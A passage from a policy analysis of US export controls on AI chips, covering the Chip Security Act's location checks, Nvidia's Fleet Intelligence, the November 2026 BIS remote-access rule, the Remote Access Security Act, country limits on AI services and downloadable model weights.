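The June text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or ships the chips. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory, because it would help with current enforcement and could later help verify an international treaty on AI. The enforcement argument is strong, because without such a record BIS cannot tell how many chips are missing.

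### Limits on Commerce's power

The June text still contains the provision that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence, or anything else that might hinder a chip's operation. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Early checks would therefore probably rely on software and firmware, which do little to protect a chip's key.

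This promise is weaker than a ban because it only describes what the Act does not order Commerce to do, and another clause leaves the department's other export powers intact. A foreign buyer could reasonably want a stronger guarantee that location checks will not later be used to disable chips. Congress could provide one by forbidding Commerce to use these particular mechanisms for that purpose. This would not weaken enforcement if the sponsors have no intention of using them that way, as the clause suggests.

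Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that the mechanisms were inconsistent with US national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would make it hard to justify a waiver over a few lost sales.

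The privacy protections are less specific. Draft regulations would have to explain how the rules apply in countries that restrict the movement of data, and Commerce would have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger protections. The optional record is more sensitive than the timed replies because it could show which company or government uses each chip and where. Existing confidentiality rules for export information would apply to the record but would not protect it from hackers.

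### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's original sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

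Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require a class of customers to use location software. Nvidia would be unlikely to do that if it thought the basic technique might not work.

The association's "untested" objection is stronger, but it supports the trial period CSET recommends more than it supports rejecting the Act. The Act does not depend on any one method, so Commerce could begin with audits and certification where delay checks performed badly. The trial would also show whether chips that accurately report a location near the Chinese border could pass.

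The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new staff would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The estimate does not mention staff to investigate missing chips, so Congress would need to budget for that work separately.

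The budget office also expects the Act's mandates to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. The estimate excludes the cost of any new condition for obtaining an export licence, because exporters have no automatic right to one. Under the mandate that the office did count, companies that need no licence must hand over information they already have. The estimate therefore shows little about what manufacturers and data centres would spend on location checks.

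### Supporters and trade critics

Supporters present the Act mainly as a way to make existing export controls work. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the national security lobbying group FDD Action, argues that the Act would make it harder for China to obtain the chips its companies use to build AI models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes that the House select committee on China recommended the Act after the Justice Department announced a case over an alleged plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China.

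The July 2025 draft also argued to exporters that if the United States could detect smuggling more easily, it could send larger shipments to more partner countries with less paperwork. The June text keeps part of this idea. It calls for Commerce to recommend looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require Commerce to offer them. Looser limits could appeal to a data centre in Malaysia that now faces a licence requirement.

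Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supports all three chip bills. She says any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would require less, because it covers only data-centre products and lets Commerce accept audits or company statements instead of a signal from the chip.

In July, China's government called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint fits the MATCH Act best, because that bill would disrupt sales by Dutch and Japanese equipment makers. A location check by itself does not stop any lawful shipment, but it could reduce American companies' sales if buyers came to see the chips as tools of US surveillance, regardless of what the checks measured.

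### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software that helps customers monitor the performance of their GPUs. It also estimates a GPU's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia described it as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

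The customer therefore supplies the evidence for a BIS audit. In its announcement, Nvidia did not promise to alert BIS automatically when a GPU moved or stopped responding. It also did not give a start date for the new requirement or say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Nvidia said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery, which could help it notice GPUs that a customer had left out of the software.

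Foreign neoclouds are a sensible place to start, since Megaspeed is one. But Nvidia said the tool covered 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported and only about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Coverage should grow once the requirement takes effect.

The requirement does not cover many other buyers, including universities, manufacturers and distributors. It also does not cover American neoclouds, even when their data centres are abroad. It would probably not have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme unless the front company had presented itself as a neocloud and Nvidia had promptly checked that the GPUs were responding.

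Fleet Intelligence cannot get signed proof of identity from older chips such as the H100, so a timed reply does not prove which GPU sent it. The software also cannot show whether a neocloud is renting its GPUs to a Chinese company, even if every GPU is where it should be.

Commerce would have to decide whether Fleet Intelligence met the Act's standard for delay checks. It could plausibly qualify on newer GPUs if outside experts tested it and BIS considered Nvidia's servers trustworthy. An independent operator would still be better for running the landmark servers, as CSET recommended, but Nvidia could maintain the software on its chips.

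### What Huang's testimony changed

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the company's announcement. Senators from both parties asked him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He admitted that smuggling was happening, so Nvidia can no longer easily oppose tracking by claiming there is no smuggling to find.

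The senators were sceptical of Nvidia's change of position. Jim Banks, the Republican who leads support for the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill but now said it supported it. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied successfully to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. Scott asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

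Their scepticism is a good reason to put the requirement into law even if Fleet Intelligence works well. Nvidia can change its own policy at any time, just as DJI removed its no-fly zones without asking a regulator. The Act would make Commerce responsible for the rule and treat violations as breaches of export law. But unless the final text requires companies to report failed checks, BIS might have to ask Nvidia or its customers which chips had stopped responding.

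## Can location limits contain AI models and cloud computing?

A chip can stay where its export licence allows while somebody in another country uses it. Suppose the data centre in Johor rents its chips to a company in Shenzhen, China. The company's engineers send programs and data over the internet, the chips run them in Malaysia, and the results go back to China. The chips still respond to the landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, and an inspector would find all of them in their racks.

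Remote access is the use of chips in one country over a network from another. Supporters of stricter rules argue that it effectively exports computing power without shipping a processor, according to Williams (2026) in *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud*. A company can also pay for access to a finished AI model running on someone else's hardware, or download a model and run it on its own machines.

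### Why renting was easier than buying

In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in a country even if shipping the same chips there required a licence. BIS treated software similarly. Letting a foreign customer run a program on an American server was not an export as long as the customer could not download the program or receive its code.

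Since November 2023, BIS has required exporters to get a licence before selling advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this applies wherever the buyer is located (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still rent an H100 there without a licence, even though an exporter would need one to sell it the chip.

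BIS began to address remote use in January 2026, in the same rule that opened the way for some chip sales to China. Applicants for a licence to make these sales must list remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

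These conditions leave much of the checking to a company in China, where American investigators have little chance of verifying the results. They also apply only to chips sold under that policy, so they did not cover the data centre in Johor.

### What the November rule restricts

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The licence requirement applies only when chips will give companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries remote access to a "significant" volume of computing power, and BIS decides each application case by case.

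The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

The rule requires no licence if the Johor data centre rents 500 H100s to the Shenzhen company, a total of 7.9 million, but it does require one for 1,000 H100s, a total of 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work over a network. The operator would therefore need a licence to supply 500 H100s from Johor and 500 from a linked site in Singapore.

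This threshold of 760 H100s is sensible for large training runs. A run that uses 100,000 H100s for three months would take about 33 years on 760. A university or small company that rents far fewer chips will stay under the limit, while a developer training a leading model will exceed it many times over.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States, including those installed in foreign-made servers. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips and goes over the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that the rule's claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so operators could face disputes over what they did before November.

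Four kinds of company now have to check someone else:

| Who must check | Whom they must check | What they are looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter or reseller | The buyer and the data centre it will supply | Large-scale computing for companies from China, Macau or embargoed countries |
| Data-centre operator | Its cloud customers | Direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries |
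| Exporter using the exception for US companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | The buyer and its ultimate parent | A headquarters in the United States |
| Chinese buyer licensed under the January policy | Its own remote users | Companies and military users on US prohibited lists |

The exception for US companies also depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS has to enforce. This surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

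BIS cannot watch what happens inside a Malaysian data centre, but it can deny the operator more American chips. That threat should work on operators that want to stay in business. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing under the rule. This gives their governments some reason to help, although a small country might instead buy its chips elsewhere.

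### Checking ownership and use

Landmark servers use the speed of light, which no customer can change, to check location. Investigators have no comparable check for ownership and must establish it from company records and contracts. A commentator quoted by Asia Times points out that a chain of owners can run through several jurisdictions and that foreign governments have no obligation to help Washington trace it.

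Besides location checks, Avellar and Grunewald rate ways to check customers. They give a medium rating to enhanced customer checks, in which an exporter searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. They consider these checks useful for screening customers before a sale but not for monitoring them afterwards. For example, a data centre that checked a new customer thoroughly in March could miss a change of owner in June unless it checked again.

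They also give medium marks to audits of the computing power a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. These audits suit the November threshold better, because the operator's own records should show whether a customer rented 500 chips or 1,000. But they intrude more on the operator and cannot reveal a hidden owner by themselves. BIS would probably benefit most from combining the two, with auditors examining the largest customers' ownership first.

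Checking what a customer does with the chips is harder. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because BIS considers them less of a threat. But GPUs bought for a recommender system can also train a language model. An exporter can compare a customer's declared use with its known business, but Avellar and Grunewald give that check a low rating. A large retailer could truthfully say it runs an online shop while also developing AI models.

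Confidential computing makes this harder, because it prevents even the data centre's operator from seeing what a customer is running. Operators can still see how many chips a customer rents and for how long. That information is much more useful for enforcing a limit on quantity than for checking an exemption for one kind of use, so BIS should at least require the largest companies claiming the exemption to open their records to an auditor.

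### A bill to regulate access itself

The November rule is aimed at foreign data centres and relies on BIS's power to require a licence when somebody exports chips or transfers them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to chips directly, including chips inside the United States.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network connection from a different location. The definition also includes any other access that Commerce specifies in regulations, according to the official summary reproduced by CongressDocket. A company in Shenzhen renting chips in Virginia would clearly fit. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could require licences and impose penalties.

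The power applies only after a determination that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would therefore not ban any cloud service on the day it became law. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and amounts of computing power to control.

Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, brought the Remote Access Security Act to the House floor on 12 January 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed 369 to 22, then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill and a Senate companion, arguing that adversaries should not be able to access over the internet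 what they cannot lawfully buy.

That argument is persuasive for large clusters of chips. The bill would still be useful now that BIS has acted, because the November rule leaves out data centres in the United States, where US investigators could most easily enforce a limit. The bill's weak point is that it covers software as well as hardware, so BIS could conceivably use it to control access to an AI model running on an American company's servers. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring BIS to set a minimum quantity, as the agency did in November, before regulating any type of access.

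### How AI companies limit service by country

AI companies already choose which countries to serve, and OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each publish a list. Customers send text over the internet and receive the model's answers, but the model stays on servers that the company controls or rents.

This gives an AI company an advantage that DJI and Nvidia lacked. Its customers have no device to alter, and it can refuse a request or close an account within seconds, much as SpaceX can refuse service to a Starlink terminal. But the company has difficulty knowing who its customers are, and each of the common checks establishes something different.

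| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The country a connection appears to come from | Where the person is |
| Payment details | The country of the bank that issued the card | Who uses the account |
| Phone number | The country whose network issued the number | Where its owner lives and works |
| Identity document | A person's name and nationality | The person's employer |
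| Company records | Where a business is registered and its declared owners | Owners it has not declared |

The checks can disagree even when users are honest. A Chinese student in Paris may have a French internet address but a Chinese bank card and phone number, while a French engineer visiting Shanghai for a week may have a Chinese internet address but a French bank card and phone number. An AI company that requires every check to match will turn both away, while one that accepts any single match will learn very little about where its users are.

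The right test therefore depends on what the limit is for. If a company only wants to avoid offering a service where local law forbids it, the customer's current location is what matters, and an internet address will establish that in most cases. If the company wants to keep its models from a foreign government or that government's suppliers, checking location is a poor substitute for checking ownership, because the Shenzhen company's office in Singapore could truthfully pass every geographic check.

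An ownership test deals with that case directly, but it also affects businesses that pose no obvious danger. A Chinese-owned factory in Germany that makes washing machines could lose access to a writing assistant that its local competitors use. An AI company may accept this drawback because it cannot easily investigate thousands of subsidiaries individually. It could reduce the harm by reserving the strictest test for its most capable models and largest customers.

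A banned customer also loses less than a smuggler whose server is seized, perhaps only a subscription rather than expensive equipment. An AI company has to expect some banned users to return, so one successful block is weak evidence that the limit works overall.

Large-scale use is easier to notice because the company receives every request and can see when many accounts behave as if one organisation were running them. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining the model itself, but usually needs a great many answers. Country limits are therefore more likely to hinder a rival laboratory that needs millions of answers than one person who wants a few, and AI companies should judge these limits mainly by how much large-scale use they stop.

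### Why downloadable models escape these limits

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Their licences may forbid certain uses, but users' requests don't reach the developer's servers, so the developer can't refuse them or close anyone's account.

Copying weights is also far easier than smuggling chips. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a bar of chocolate. If the developer changes its mind, it can delete its own copy and stop releasing new models, but the copies other people have made will keep working.

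In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the export classification it had created for weights. The control would not have restricted weights that developers had already published.

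The value of a country limit on closed models depends on how good the downloadable alternatives are. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's downloadable models as highly competitive. If such a model matched today's best closed ones in six months, even a perfect limit would delay a determined user by only six months. That delay can matter a great deal when the user wants a newly discovered cyberattack technique, but much less when they want to translate manuals.

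Someone still needs hardware to run a downloaded model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Thirteen smuggled chips would be useless for training a leading model but could run one someone else had trained. The November threshold of about 760 H100s is enough for 58 copies of a one-terabyte model, so it restricts training much more than use.

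### Has AI outgrown hardware controls?

The think tank Chatham House argues that export controls put too much weight on chips. It accepts that controlling hardware made sense in the Cold War, when a country's computing power depended almost entirely on the machines it had, but thinks changes in AI have since made chips a much weaker point of control.

Chatham House's central argument is that developers can now improve a model by designing it better or running it more efficiently, without using more computing power. DeepSeek released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors charged, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic training data. It compares this with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that appeared in 2023 despite US controls on 5G technology. On this view, restrictions encouraged the companies to find other methods.

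Chatham House adds that widespread use may matter more than having the best model. Small models that do one job well can run on modest hardware, and a country whose businesses adopt them quickly could gain more than a rival with a slightly better model that few people use. It also says smuggling is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

More efficient training methods also help the developers with the most chips. Suppose two developers each discover how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power. The one with 100,000 chips can now do what used to take a million, while the one with 10,000 can do what used to take 100,000. The first still has ten times the effective computing power. Efficiency gains would erase that lead only if extra computing power stopped improving models, or if the smaller developer kept its methods secret.

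Buyers in China pay large markups for smuggled chips, which suggests that chips still matter. Chatham House concedes that export controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do impressive work under such a limit, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

Running a model for many users also takes hardware. One copy of the trillion-weight model needs 13 H100s, so a service that runs 1,000 copies would need 13,000. Better software will reduce that number, but it will also make answers cheaper, which encourages people to use the service more. A country short of chips would probably have to ration access to its best models or offer people smaller ones.

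Both sides are right, but about different goals. Chip controls can slow a rival's largest training runs and limit how widely it offers its best models. They cannot keep a particular ability from the rival for long, because each improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips that ability requires. Governments that want to preserve a lead have good reason to keep the controls, but preventing any dangerous use of AI abroad will require other measures as well.

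Chatham House proposes adding limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what people can ask a model to do and at what scale. A customer would find it harder to evade all three than just one. Allied governments would have to adopt them together, since a customer refused in one country could otherwise go to another. The proposal is sound for rented chips and hosted models, but none of these measures would restrict someone running downloaded weights on a few private machines.

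Efficiency gains will also weaken the November rule unless BIS updates it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a fifth each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 20,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and 800 after three, which is barely above the licensing threshold. BIS could lower the threshold each year, but the rule would then cover more universities and ordinary businesses, and data centres would have to trace the ownership of many more customers.
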